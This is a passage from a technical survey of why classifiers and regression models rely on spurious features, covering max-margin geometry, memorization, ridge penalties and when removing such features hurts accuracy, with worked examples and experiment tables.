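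According to the exact relation, the max-margin classifier for this training set puts nearly all its weight on the core coordinate and should score close to 100% on the test data. Separating the data without the core coordinate takes about 256 noise coordinates. The training set has 298, so this separation is barely possible and requires a squared norm of around 95. The formula holds for large samples, and the threshold varies somewhat between datasets, but a modest shift would not change the conclusion. The failure in the simulation is therefore mostly due to incomplete convergence.

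Puli and colleagues point out that the training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so the model was not stuck at a poor solution. But a tiny loss is weak evidence about the direction of the weights, as the statistical-skew calculations show. Training can also fit noise quickly. An update on one minority point changes the noise part of that point's own margin about 300 times as much as the core part, although the core part accumulates over all the points and the noise part mostly does not. The optimizer may also matter, since an adaptive method takes a different path from plain gradient descent.

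Two other runs by Puli and colleagues fit this reading. With d = 200 and n = 1,000, the trained model still had some weight on the spurious coordinate but reached 100% test accuracy. Training in this setting converges to the core-only classifier, so the leftover weight must come from slow convergence. With d = 800, a model trained with a very small penalty on the squared norm reached about 50% test accuracy. The max-margin classifier in the table would reach about 51% on the same mix of groups, though the agreement may be partly luck because the run used the adaptive optimizer AdamW. Still, the max-margin classifier itself performs badly at d = 800, so this run illustrates the theorem better than the main simulation does.

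### The earlier analysis with a noisy core feature

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the idea that a classifier might use the spurious feature for most points and noise for the rest. They proposed that minimum-norm solutions use noise to fit as few points as possible, because each one fitted this way adds to the norm.

Their linear model has one core coordinate, equal to the label plus noise of variance σ²_core, and one spurious coordinate with noise of variance σ²_spu. It also has N noise coordinates whose total squared length stays near a constant σ²_noise as N grows. The theorem says that, for large enough N, the max-margin classifier errs on at least two thirds of new points in its worst group, with high probability, if

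- there are at least 2,000 majority points for every minority point, and at least 100 minority points,
- σ²_core ≥ 1,
- σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority points, and
- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600².

The smallest training set that qualifies has 200,000 majority points, and its spurious coordinate may have a noise variance of at most 0.004.

The proof depends on how many training points a classifier must use noise to fit. A classifier that uses the spurious coordinate needs noise only for the minority points. One that uses the core coordinate without the spurious one needs noise for a fixed fraction of all n points, because the core value is often too small or has the wrong sign. Fitting that many points requires a squared norm of at least a constant times n/σ²_noise, so when minority points are rare, using the spurious coordinate gives a smaller norm.

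In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core-only classifier fits no points by noise, yet the max-margin classifier fits k of them this way because doing so adds less to the norm than a core weight of 1 would. The number of points fitted by noise therefore does not explain their result. Noise also plays nearly the opposite role from the one it plays in the result of Sagawa and colleagues. Their result requires short noise vectors, so that fitting the many points the core coordinate gets wrong takes a large norm, whereas the result of Puli and colleagues requires long ones, so that the few exceptions can be fitted with a small norm. In both cases the max-margin classifier minimizes the norm, which tracks the number of fitted points only when the other weights add little to it by comparison.

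### Does the effect require overparameterization?

Sagawa and colleagues argue that overparameterization worsens the effect of spurious correlations. In their experiments, larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for networks wide enough to fit the training set. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. A model with 90 of these combinations had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%. In a synthetic version, larger models no longer had higher worst-group error when the groups were balanced, or when they replaced the spurious signal with noise centered on zero.

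Puli and colleagues object that a linear model can fail even when it has fewer parameters than training points and a core feature fully predicts the label. They add that the spurious feature in Sagawa and colleagues' setting improves prediction on the training distribution, so that setting cannot explain failures where the spurious feature adds no information.

Both points are fair, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size when they trained with the ordinary loss. They claimed only that a reweighted loss, which gives every group the same total weight, reduces this error in small models but fails to do so in large ones.

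Reweighting can work when no classifier fits all the data, because the classifier must trade errors in one group against errors in another. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues without noise coordinates, the noisy core coordinate leaves some training points on the wrong side, and reweighting keeps the worst-group error below 25%. Once the data are separable, reweighting no longer affects the max-margin limit. Overparameterization makes the data separable in Sagawa and colleagues' setting. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core coordinate separates the classes at any model size, so reweighting would not change the limit there either.

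Capacity matters even with a perfect core feature. At a minority share of 10%, the max-margin classifier needs about one noise coordinate for every four training points before it uses the spurious coordinate at all. Holstege and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation of a similar model with 1,000 points and a minority share of about 10%. As they added noise coordinates while keeping the total noise variance fixed, ordinary logistic regression performed worse on data without the spurious correlation. This mechanism depends on whether the model can fit the minority points without the core feature, which may take far fewer parameters than there are training points.

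Other forms of geometric skew don't require even that much: the classifier in the obesity experiment had only 20 weights.

### Memorization as the missing ingredient

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue that spurious correlations do the most harm when combined with memorization. They trained classifiers on data like that of Puli and colleagues, with a correlation of 90% and a spurious feature five times as large as the core feature. Without noise coordinates, the model first learned the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the examples where the spurious feature disagreed with the label, and became accurate on both groups. With noise coordinates, it used the noise to fit those exceptions and never shifted to the core feature.

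They also looked for memorization on Waterbirds. They scored each training picture by how much adding it to the training set changes the model's confidence in that picture's correct label, and they approximated this change rather than retraining for every picture. After ordinary training, birds on the unusual background had higher scores than birds on the usual one. Fitted noise would produce this result, but pictures that are hard for other reasons would also score high.

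Their theorem has two parts. As the noise vanishes, the classifier's accuracy on new points approaches 100%. With noise of fixed variance, its prediction on every new point approaches the label indicated by the spurious feature. The second part assumes that the number of noise coordinates d is much larger than log n and the spurious scale is much larger than the noise's standard deviation times √(d/m), where m is the number of majority points. It also assumes that the penalty λ on the squared norm shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so it does not directly describe the max-margin limit.

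These conditions are too weak. The proof by Bayat and colleagues relies on Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues, which requires d to be large compared with k·log(3n), not just log n. One counterexample has a million training points, a minority share of 10%, 1,000 noise coordinates of variance 1, a spurious scale of 5 and λ = 0.01, with no noise in the core and spurious coordinates. These values easily satisfy the stated conditions, but the penalized solution has a core weight of about 2.9 and a spurious contribution of about 1.2. It classifies nearly all new minority points correctly, because a classifier with only 1,000 noise coordinates has far too few to memorize 100,000 exceptions.

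Classifiers can also fail without memorization. The two-feature example of geometric skew has no noise coordinates, but its classifier still relies on the background. The contrast Bayat and colleagues draw holds when the core feature has almost the same value for every member of a class.

### The same question in regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear models that predict a number by minimizing squared error. Each input has a core part and a spurious part that are correlated, and the label depends only on the core part plus noise. They measure reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core part with one from an unrelated input and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

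With more training points than parameters, ordinary least squares puts zero weight on the spurious part on average over the label noise. The fitted weights equal the true weights, which are zero on the spurious part, plus an error that depends only on that noise. Max-margin classification differs because it accepts any margin of at least 1, while squared error penalizes any deviation from the label. On the data of Puli and colleagues with d < n, least squares would recover the core coordinate exactly.

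The spurious part enters with ridge regularization, a penalty on the squared norm. For large samples, Bombari and Mondelli derive an exact formula for the covariance in terms of the data's covariance matrix and an effective penalty τ. With one core and one spurious feature, each of variance 1 and with correlation α, it reduces to

α²τ/((1 + τ)² - α²).

This is zero at τ = 0, rises to a maximum at τ = √(1 - α²), then falls as the penalty shrinks all predictions toward zero. For α = 0.8, which corresponds to two-valued features that agree 90% of the time, the weights change as follows.

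| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

A squared penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight, so minimizing it shifts some of the weight to the correlated spurious feature. The ratio of spurious to core weight keeps growing with τ, even after the covariance starts to fall.

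Bombari and Mondelli then connect this result to overparameterization. They consider a random features model, which passes random combinations of the input variables through a fixed nonlinear function and trains only the final linear layer. When the number of random features is much larger than n, the model's predictions match those of ridge regression on the original input variables, even if it is trained without a penalty. The implied ridge penalty is proportional to the number of input variables divided by n, and to the strength of the function's nonlinear part relative to its linear part.

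Overparameterization can therefore make a model depend on a spurious feature when ordinary least squares would not, but the size of this effect depends on the nonlinearity. In a test with 800 inputs and 2,000 training points, hyperbolic tangent features gave an implied penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive covariance. A more nearly linear function gave an implied penalty of about 0.005 and a covariance near zero.

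The penalty that minimizes test error on the original distribution also tends to increase reliance on the spurious part. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when there are enough training points per input and the core coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, this penalty lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rises with the penalty. While the correlation holds, the spurious part helps make up for errors in the estimated core weights.

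## Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Practitioners sometimes remove features that mislead a classifier on the minority group, for example by deleting identity terms from comments before training a toxicity detector, or by cutting the background out of photographs. This often lowers accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list two known causes. The core features may be too noisy to predict the label alone, or removing the spurious feature may damage them. They then show that accuracy can drop even without either cause, by comparing a core model, trained without the spurious feature, with a full model, trained with it.

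### Noisy core features

Khani and Liang had studied noisy core features earlier, in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019). Their example is judging students' knowledge from imperfect evidence such as exam scores. Suppose half the students attend school A, where knowledge averages +1, and half attend school B, where it averages -1. Within each school, knowledge has variance 1. The exam score equals knowledge plus independent noise of variance 1. School is the spurious feature because it correlates with knowledge now but may not later.

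Across both schools, knowledge has variance 2 (1 within the schools and 1 between them) and the score has variance 3. The best linear prediction from the score alone is 2/3 of the score, with a mean squared error of 2 - 2²/3 ≈ 0.67. Within a school, knowledge has variance 1 and the score has variance 2, so a predictor that also uses the school takes half the score and adds ½ for school A or subtracts ½ for school B. Its error is 1 - 1²/2 = 0.5, so dropping the school raises the error to about 0.67.

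The core measurement in this example, the score, is not fully predictive because it measures knowledge only approximately, and the school provides information that the score lacks. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The result depends on how noisy the score is.

| Noise variance | Difference between schools at equal scores | Error with school | Error without school |
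|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

Both predictors treat the schools unequally, in different ways. When the predictor ignores the school, its predictions are too low by 1/3 on average for students at school A and too high by 1/3 on average at school B. Using the school makes the average error zero at both schools, but two students with the same score get predictions that differ by 1 if they attend different schools.

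The benefit of using the school also depends on the correlation lasting. If knowledge later averages 0 at both schools, the predictor that uses the school has an error of 0.75, and the one that uses only the score has an error of 0.56. Khani and Liang show that retraining corrects this only gradually. If K batches of new data join one batch of old data, the unwarranted difference between groups shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

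*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a general formula for the error that such reliance adds. If the spurious feature carries no information about the target at deployment beyond what the core features carry, the squared error equals the error of the predictor after averaging out the spurious feature, plus the variance that feature adds to the output. In the example, averaging out the school leaves half the score, with an error of 0.5, and the ±½ adds 0.25. Dropping the school before training gives a different predictor, which uses 2/3 of the score and has an error of 0.56. So the formula proves that reliance on the school lowers accuracy after the shift, but not that a model trained without the school must be better.

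Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, which cover crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school students' grades. They defined the groups by race or sex and added the noise to every feature except group membership. Where the groups had different means, the weight on group membership grew with the noise, as the theory predicts, even though the true relationships in these data are probably not linear.

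*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for linear models whose core features cause the label. Measurement noise in the causal features gives the non-causal features a nonzero weight, and adding noise to the non-causal features shifts weight back to the causal ones.

### Removal that damages the core features

Many removal methods edit a network's internal representation until a linear classifier can no longer predict the spurious feature from it, and this edit can also remove useful information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested this with a method that repeatedly finds a direction that predicts the spurious feature and projects it out. Removing word overlap, the extent to which two texts share words, caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing punctuation had little effect. The proposed explanation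 is that the label depends on combinations of features that include word overlap, so erasing the overlap also erases those combinations.

Another weakness of such methods is that they need a classifier that detects only the spurious feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a classifier trained to detect one feature will usually also use features correlated with it. When the spurious feature correlates with the label, these include the core features, so projecting out the classifier's direction removes part of the core features too.

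### Perfect core features and too few examples

In their later analysis, Khani and Liang exclude both problems. Each input has d core features, in a vector z. The target is an exact linear function of them, y = θ*·z, and so is the spurious feature, s = β*·z. The spurious feature therefore adds no information, and deleting it leaves every core feature intact. There are fewer training examples than core features, and the models with and without the spurious feature both use the smallest weights that fit every example exactly.

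The smallest case has two core features, with θ* = [2, 2] and β* = [1, α], and one training example, with z = [1, 0], s = 1 and y = 2. The second core feature is zero in this example, so the data contain no evidence about its weight.

The core model sets the first weight to 2 and the second to 0, with squared norm 4. The full model can split the work between the first core feature and s. It gives each of them a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 2. On a new input, it predicts

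z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The full model therefore gives the second core feature an effective weight of α, even though the training examples contain no information about that feature. The true weight is 2, and the core model gives the feature weight 0. If α is 2, the full model is exactly right everywhere. If α is -1, the full model's weight is off by 3, while the core model's is off by only 2. Deleting s raises the error whenever α lies between 0 and 4.

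For the general case, let Π be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. Applied to a weight vector, it keeps the part that the training data can reveal. The core model's weights are Πθ*. If the full model gives s a weight w, the core features only have to fit what remains of the target, (θ* - wβ*)·z, and the smallest weights that do so are Π(θ* - wβ*). The total squared norm is

‖Πθ* - wΠβ*‖² + w².

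Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (θ*·Πβ*)/(1 + β*·Πβ*).

In the two-feature example, this weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, as above. The weight is large when, in the directions the training data cover, the target and the spurious feature depend on the core features in similar ways. Whether it helps on new data depends on the directions the training data do not cover.

### When the full model is more accurate

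Let a = (I - Π)θ* and b = (I - Π)β* be the parts of the two weight vectors that the training data leave undetermined. On a new input, the core model's error is a·z, and the full model's error is (a - wb)·z. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over a test group. Squaring and averaging gives

error of full model - error of core model = w²·bᵀΣb - 2w·aᵀΣb.

Proposition 1 of Khani and Liang follows directly. The full model has the lower error exactly when w has the same sign as aᵀΣb and

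|w| < 2·|aᵀΣb|/(bᵀΣb).

Using the spurious feature s helps only if the target and s are related in the unseen directions in the same way as in the seen ones, and strongly enough. Equivalently, each test group has its own best weight for s, aᵀΣb/(bᵀΣb), which the training data don't determine, and the learned weight helps if it lies between zero and twice that value.

Because Σ differs between groups, removing the same feature can help one group and hurt another. Take θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, -2], again with a single training example, z = [1, 0, 0]. The core model uses the weights [2, 0, 0], and the full model in effect uses [2, 2, -2]. The full model gets the second weight right and the third badly wrong. If the second and third features are uncorrelated in a group, with mean zero, removing s raises that group's error when the second feature varies more than three times as much as the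 third, and lowers it when it varies less than that. (The paper's text interchanges the two features, and its printed condition is also wrong.)

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already found that correct information can make a minimum-norm fit worse. Suppose the first two true weights are 4 and 0, and the training data don't constrain either. The model sets both to 0. Now add a correctly labeled example in which both features equal 1, so that y = 4. The smallest weights that fit it are 2 and 2. The error on the first weight falls from 4 to 2, but the error on the second rises from 0 to 2. If the second feature's variance at test time is more than three times the first's, the total error increases. In both papers, the error increases because the data leave some weights undetermined and minimizing the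 norm fills them in, with a result that depends on the coordinates in which we measure the norm.

### Disjoint features and balanced data

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when it depends on entirely different core features from the target. Suppose the target is the first of three core features, the spurious feature s is the second, and the only training example is [1, 1, 1]. The core model puts a weight of 1/3 on each core feature. The full model puts 1/4 on each of them and 1/4 on s. Now consider two test inputs whose target is 1.

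- For [1, 1, -2], s is 1. The core model predicts 0 and the full model 1/4.
- For [1, -1, 0], s is -1. The core model again predicts 0, and the full model -1/4.

Removing s hurts on the first input and helps on the second. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen for any θ* and β* that are not multiples of each other, given at least four core features and few enough examples. In each case, some training set makes the full model better than the model without s on one test set and worse on another. If β* is a multiple of θ*, the full model is never worse, because its weight on s moves every unseen weight part of the way toward its true value.

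Balancing the data doesn't settle the matter either. Written in terms of the training data, the weight on s is

w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S),

where Z holds the training inputs, and S and Y list the values of s and y. Balance makes SᵀY zero, but the matrix between the two lists changes how much each example counts. Take four examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1, with perpendicular inputs. If the two inputs on which y and s agree have squared length 1 and the other two have squared length 4, then

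w = (2 - 2/4)/(1 + 2 + 2/4) ≈ 0.43.

A shorter input needs larger core weights to reach the same target, so using s to fit it reduces the weight norm more. This is the regression counterpart of geometric skew. The spurious feature gets a positive weight because the examples that agree with it need larger core weights, even though there are no more of them than examples that disagree.

In an example from Khani and Liang, the spurious feature s and the label y take the same values at test time as in training, yet the full model does worse than the model without s. They also prove that unless the list of labels Y is a multiple of the list of spurious-feature values S, either model can be better for the same Y and S. To tell which is better, practitioners would need to know how the core features vary, which a table of label and spurious-feature counts does not show.

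### Removing one spurious feature of several

Real data contain many spurious features, and removing one can shift weight to another. Suppose θ* = [2, 2, 2] and there are two spurious features, s₁ with weights [1, -3, 0] and s₂ with weights [1, 0, -3]. The training example is [1, 0, 0], so both spurious features equal 1.

| Spurious features included | Weight on s₁ | Equivalent core weights |
|---|---|---|
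| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | [2, -2, -2] |
| s₁ only | 1 | [2, -3, 0] |
| neither | 0 | [2, 0, 0] |

Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ by half. In a group where only the second core feature varies, the squared error per unit of variance rises from 16 to 25. In a group where only the third core feature varies, it falls from 16 to 4. Removing both s₁ and s₂ brings the error to 4 for each group. Removing only one spurious feature can therefore leave some groups with a higher error than removing neither or both.

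The effect occurs when the two spurious features are positively related in the training data and both carry positive weight, because removing one then increases the weight on the other. Khani and Liang observed a mild version when predicting whether people in CelebA photographs wear lipstick. When they dropped hair color and kept earrings, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, reports a similar finding by Li and colleagues that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others.

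### What carries over to max-margin classifiers

These theorems concern squared-error regression, where the model must match each target exactly rather than reach a margin of at least 1. One part of the argument nevertheless carries over unchanged. Whenever s = β*·z, a full model with core weights θ and spurious weight w makes the same predictions as a model on the core features alone with weights v = θ + wβ*. The smallest squared norm that achieves this is

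‖v‖² - (β*·v)²/(1 + ‖β*‖²).

Including the spurious feature s therefore reduces the norm of weight vectors that point along β*. Any method that picks the smallest norm, including max-margin classification, then favors those vectors more than it would without s. Deleting s removes this preference without removing any information, since the core features still determine s.

The effect on accuracy is different because classification depends only on the sign of the score. Suppose the true label is the sign of z₁ + z₂, and the only training point is [1, 0], with s = 1 and label +1. The core classifier uses the sign of z₁. The full classifier puts ½ on z₁ and ½ on s, so it uses the sign of z₁ + (α/2)z₂. If both features are standard normal at test time, the core classifier errs on 25% of inputs, while the full classifier errs on none for α = 2, 19% for α = 10 and 40% for α = -1. The full classifier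 is more accurate than the core classifier for every positive α. Overshooting the right weight does less harm here than in regression, where α = 10 would have made the full model far worse than the core model.

Once noiseless training examples span all the directions of the core features, exact fitting determines every core weight, and the full and core models make the same predictions. A max-margin classifier can still use the spurious feature with that much data, because its constraints are inequalities, which don't determine the weights. In the obesity experiment, the classifier relied on the public transport feature even though it had only 20 weights and hundreds of training examples.

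### Experiments with images and comments

Khani and Liang tested their predictions on three classification tasks, each with few labeled examples and repeated 50 times. In Double-MNIST, each input was a pair of digit images. The label was the value of the left digit, and the spurious feature was the value of the right digit, which matched the left one about 90% of the time. In CelebA, the task was to recognize lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. Each of these two tasks used a small neural network and 1,000 labeled examples. The third task was to detect toxic comments, with 17 identity terms as the spurious feature. It used logistic regression on word frequencies and 500 labeled examples.

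Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy in all three cases, from 92.7% to 92.1% on Double-MNIST, from 83.5% to 82.5% on CelebA and from 90.1% to 89.0% on the comments. These drops were small but well outside the variation between runs. The changes within groups were much larger.

| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
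| Double-MNIST, digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| CelebA, neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| CelebA, earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| CelebA, lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| CelebA, both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Average accuracy falls because the test data have the same correlation as the training data, so most test examples (90% on Double-MNIST and about 68% on CelebA) belong to groups that benefit from the spurious feature. If each group counted equally, removing the feature would raise accuracy from 75.0% to 79.5% on Double-MNIST and from 73.3% to 77.6% on CelebA. On the comments, removal also narrowed the largest accuracy gap between identity terms, from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among harmless ones.

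On Double-MNIST, even the core model is much less accurate when the two digits differ (64.1%) than when they match (94.8%). Its input no longer includes the right-hand digit's label but still includes that digit's image. This fits the theory, in which the core features still determine the spurious feature s after s is removed.

Double-MNIST also provides the best evidence that the drop comes from too few examples rather than noisy core features. Khani and Liang found that the gap between the two models shrank as they added training data, whereas with noisy core features the full model would keep its advantage however much data there was. The cause is less clear for the comments, because whether a remark is toxic sometimes depends on which group it mentions, and some annotations were biased. Deleting identity terms therefore removed information about the recorded labels, and Khani and Liang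 accept that part of the drop on this dataset is unavoidable. In CelebA, a photograph may not always show whether someone is wearing lipstick, so noise could contribute there as well.

### Robust self-training

If the full model is more accurate because of what it implies about directions absent from the training data, a model without s could in principle learn the same thing from unlabeled data. Khani and Liang do this with robust self-training, a method developed to make models resistant to small input perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues had proved that in noiseless linear regression, this method lowers worst-case error without raising ordinary error.

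1. Train the full model on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to predict targets for many unlabeled examples, for which s is known.
3. Train a core model, without s, on the true labels and these predictions together.

In the linear setting, if the unlabeled examples span all directions, the new model's weights are Πθ* + w(I - Π)β*. Its predictions equal the full model's whenever s = β*·z. In the two-feature example, these weights are [2, α]. The unlabeled data contain no information about the target, but they show how s depends on the core features, which is enough to replace s.

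Changing the spurious feature s doesn't affect the self-trained model's predictions, because the model doesn't take s as an input. To measure that benefit, Khani and Liang set s to its least favorable value for each test input. The full model's accuracy fell to 47.3% on Double-MNIST, 66.7% on CelebA and 74.9% on the comments, while the self-trained model kept its ordinary accuracy of 92.7%, 83.2% and 89.6%. When s is left unchanged, the self-trained model is as accurate as the full model on Double-MNIST, and its accuracy is between those of the core and full models on the other two tasks.

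But robustness to changes in s does not guarantee accuracy, because the self-trained model copies the full model's implied weights even when they are wrong. If α is -1, it makes the same errors as the full model and is less accurate than a core model trained on the labels alone. On Double-MNIST, when the digits differ, the self-trained model reaches 56.7% accuracy, much closer to the full model's 53.4% than to the core model's 64.1%. On CelebA, by contrast, it reaches 58.7% on people wearing only earrings, almost the same as the core model. This may be because the small network can easily read the right digit from an image but cannot easily detect earrings in a photograph, so it could not reproduce the full model's reliance on them.

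The source of the unlabeled data also matters. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), the unlabeled data comes from the new setting, where the spurious correlation is absent. Self-training can then move a model away from the spurious feature if the classes are well separated and the initial classifier is reasonably accurate.

### When to keep the feature

Later research has mostly examined how a feature's relation to the target changes between settings. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) simulated a target that depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all features did better than the model with only the causal feature when the non-causal features had the same relation to the target at test time, but worse when that relation reversed sign.

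Suppose the causal and non-causal features are uncorrelated. Let the non-causal part of the target have variance V in training, and let its coefficients shrink to a fraction c of their training values at test time. Apart from unavoidable noise, the model with all features has an error of (1 - c)²V, and the model with only the causal features has an error of c²V. Keeping the non-causal features therefore gives a lower error when c exceeds one half. This matches the condition in Proposition 1 that a learned weight helps if it is less than twice the best weight in the new setting.

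A feature's relation to the target can thus weaken considerably before removing the feature improves accuracy. This may explain the results in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, where Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they chose the features that almost certainly influence the target, such as education and former smoking for diabetes. Models with all the features were more accurate than models with only the chosen ones on all 16 tasks, both in the original setting and in a new one. Even adding consequences of the target, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in new settings.

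Machlanski and colleagues object that the causal features Nastl and Hardt chose were often not stable. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race count as causal, but their relation to income differs greatly between settings. Many of the non-causal features were stable. In this report's terms, some of the features Nastl and Hardt kept were not core, and many of those they left out were not spurious. Their result is therefore evidence against using causal status to decide which features to remove, but weaker evidence about features whose correlation reverses.

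Satellite data provide a case where an additional feature does hurt. Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, gave models extra inputs, such as climate data or location, and tested the models in the original setting and in a new one. They also tried a method close to robust self-training. In this method, one model uses the extra inputs to label unlabeled examples from the original setting. A second model, which takes only the ordinary inputs, first learns to predict the extra inputs and then trains on the first model's labels.

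| Task | Setting | Without extra inputs | With extra inputs | In-N-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, predicting gender | original | 90.5% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| CelebA, predicting gender | people wearing hats | 72.6% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Cropland | original US states | 94.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Cropland | other US states | 90.3% | 84.2% | 91.9% |
| Land cover | outside Africa | 75.9% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
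| Land cover | Africa | 58.3% | 54.8% | 61.5% |

The extra inputs raised accuracy in all three original settings but lowered it in two of the new ones. For cropland, the location coordinates caused the drop. Models whose only extra input was the vegetation data did about 1.5 points better in the new states than models with no extra inputs. A model can use coordinates to interpolate between places it has seen, but not to extrapolate to new ones.

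Bombari and Mondelli give a lower bound on the error in regression when core and spurious features become independent. If the model's output and the label both have mean 0 and variance 1, and C is their measure of the model's reliance on the spurious feature, the squared error in the new setting is at least 2 - 2√(1 - C²). This bound is about 0.04 for a reliance of 0.2 and 0.4 for a reliance of 0.6. In their experiments with pictures of boats and trucks, the backgrounds that were easiest to learn produced both the highest reliance and the lowest error on ordinary test data, so selecting features by that error would mean keeping those backgrounds.

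Whether to remove a spurious feature can depend on the class, even within one dataset. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features caused errors for some classes in a large image collection but corrected errors of the core features for others, and it advises against removing them wholesale. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the predictions of stable features to exploit the spurious ones instead of discarding them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives conditions under which the change in a network's weights during fine-tuning reveals a spurious direction without group labels. Someone who knows the domain must still inspect the direction and decide whether to remove it.

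## Which mechanism applies when

The remedy for a spurious feature depends on why the classifier uses it, and low accuracy on cows in the desert can have any of several causes. Some of these causes arise only outside easy tasks. For each of their five conditions, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a small task that violates the condition and makes the classifier fail. In the task for condition 1, the core feature is noisy, as in the older explanation. In the other four tasks, the classifier fails for different geometric reasons.

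### Breaking the conditions one at a time

If the core features change at test time (condition 2), a classifier can fail without any spurious feature. Suppose an animal is a cow whenever its core feature exceeds -0.5, but all the training cows lie at 2 or 3 and all the training camels at -2 or -3. The max-margin classifier, here with an intercept, puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the nearest points. If the test cows lie at -0.4 and the test camels at -0.6, it labels them all camels. Rebalancing the groups wouldn't help, because nothing in the training data favors a boundary at -0.5 over one at 0. The classifier needs training examples near the true boundary.

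Condition 3 requires core and spurious features to be independent given the label. Suppose instead that the two always sum to 2 for cows and to -2 for camels. With B = 1.5, cows on grass then have a core feature of 0.5 and cows on sand one of 3.5. The max-margin weights are (0.5, 0.5), which give every training point a margin of exactly 1 with a norm of 0.71. Using the core feature alone would take a norm of 2. If the tie between the features breaks at test time, a cow on sand with a core feature of 0.5 scores 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5, and the classifier calls it a camel. (Nagarajan and colleagues use a sum of 1, which doubles both weights.)

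This is a geometric skew, and the formulas for a single core feature give the same weights. But here cows on sand are easier to recognize, so the skew remains however many pictures we collect. In an easy task, the minority group is easier to fit only because a small sample happens to contain few hard pictures.

Many weak spurious features (condition 4) do harm through their sum, as in the earlier example with 10,000 background details. Suppose again that each detail agrees with the label at least 60% of the time. For 10,000 images and a failure probability of 1%, the proof by Nagarajan and colleagues requires about 2,800 details. With that many, the norm of the spurious weights is at least five times the core weight. The condition printed in their paper can't be right, because 14 details would satisfy it, and the sum of 14 such details fails to point to the correct class on about 31% of images.

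In an experiment of this kind, researchers added a second channel of weakly informative pixels to MNIST digits. Each pixel agreed with the label 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. At test time every pixel pointed to the wrong class, and accuracy fell to zero. This is a severe test because the sum of the pixels was reversed and was also five to ten times larger than it typically was in training.

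Condition 5 rules out mixed features. Suppose the input is (x, x + s), where x equals the label and s is +0.5 or -0.5. The second coordinate has the right sign on every training point, whatever the correlation between s and the label. The nearest points are (1, 0.5) and its mirror image, so the max-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4). A cow (x = 1) then scores 1.2 + 0.4s. The classifier is correct over the training range but misclassifies cows when s is below -3, while a classifier that used only the first coordinate would be correct for any s.

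Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced this failure by drawing a line in the third color channel of CIFAR-10 images, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least about 27 percentage points, although the third channel held only a faint copy of the picture. When they removed that copy, so that the line no longer shared its channel with useful information, changing the line's brightness had no effect.

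### Comparing the mechanisms

The next table compares the five main mechanisms. "Unlimited data" means the training set grows while the number of features and the group proportions stay fixed.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Survives unlimited training? | Survives unlimited data? | Needs overparameterization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy core feature | A core feature that sometimes misleads | Yes | Yes | No |
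| Geometric skew | Few distinct minority points, which cost less norm to fit | Yes | Only if the norm cost keeps growing | No |
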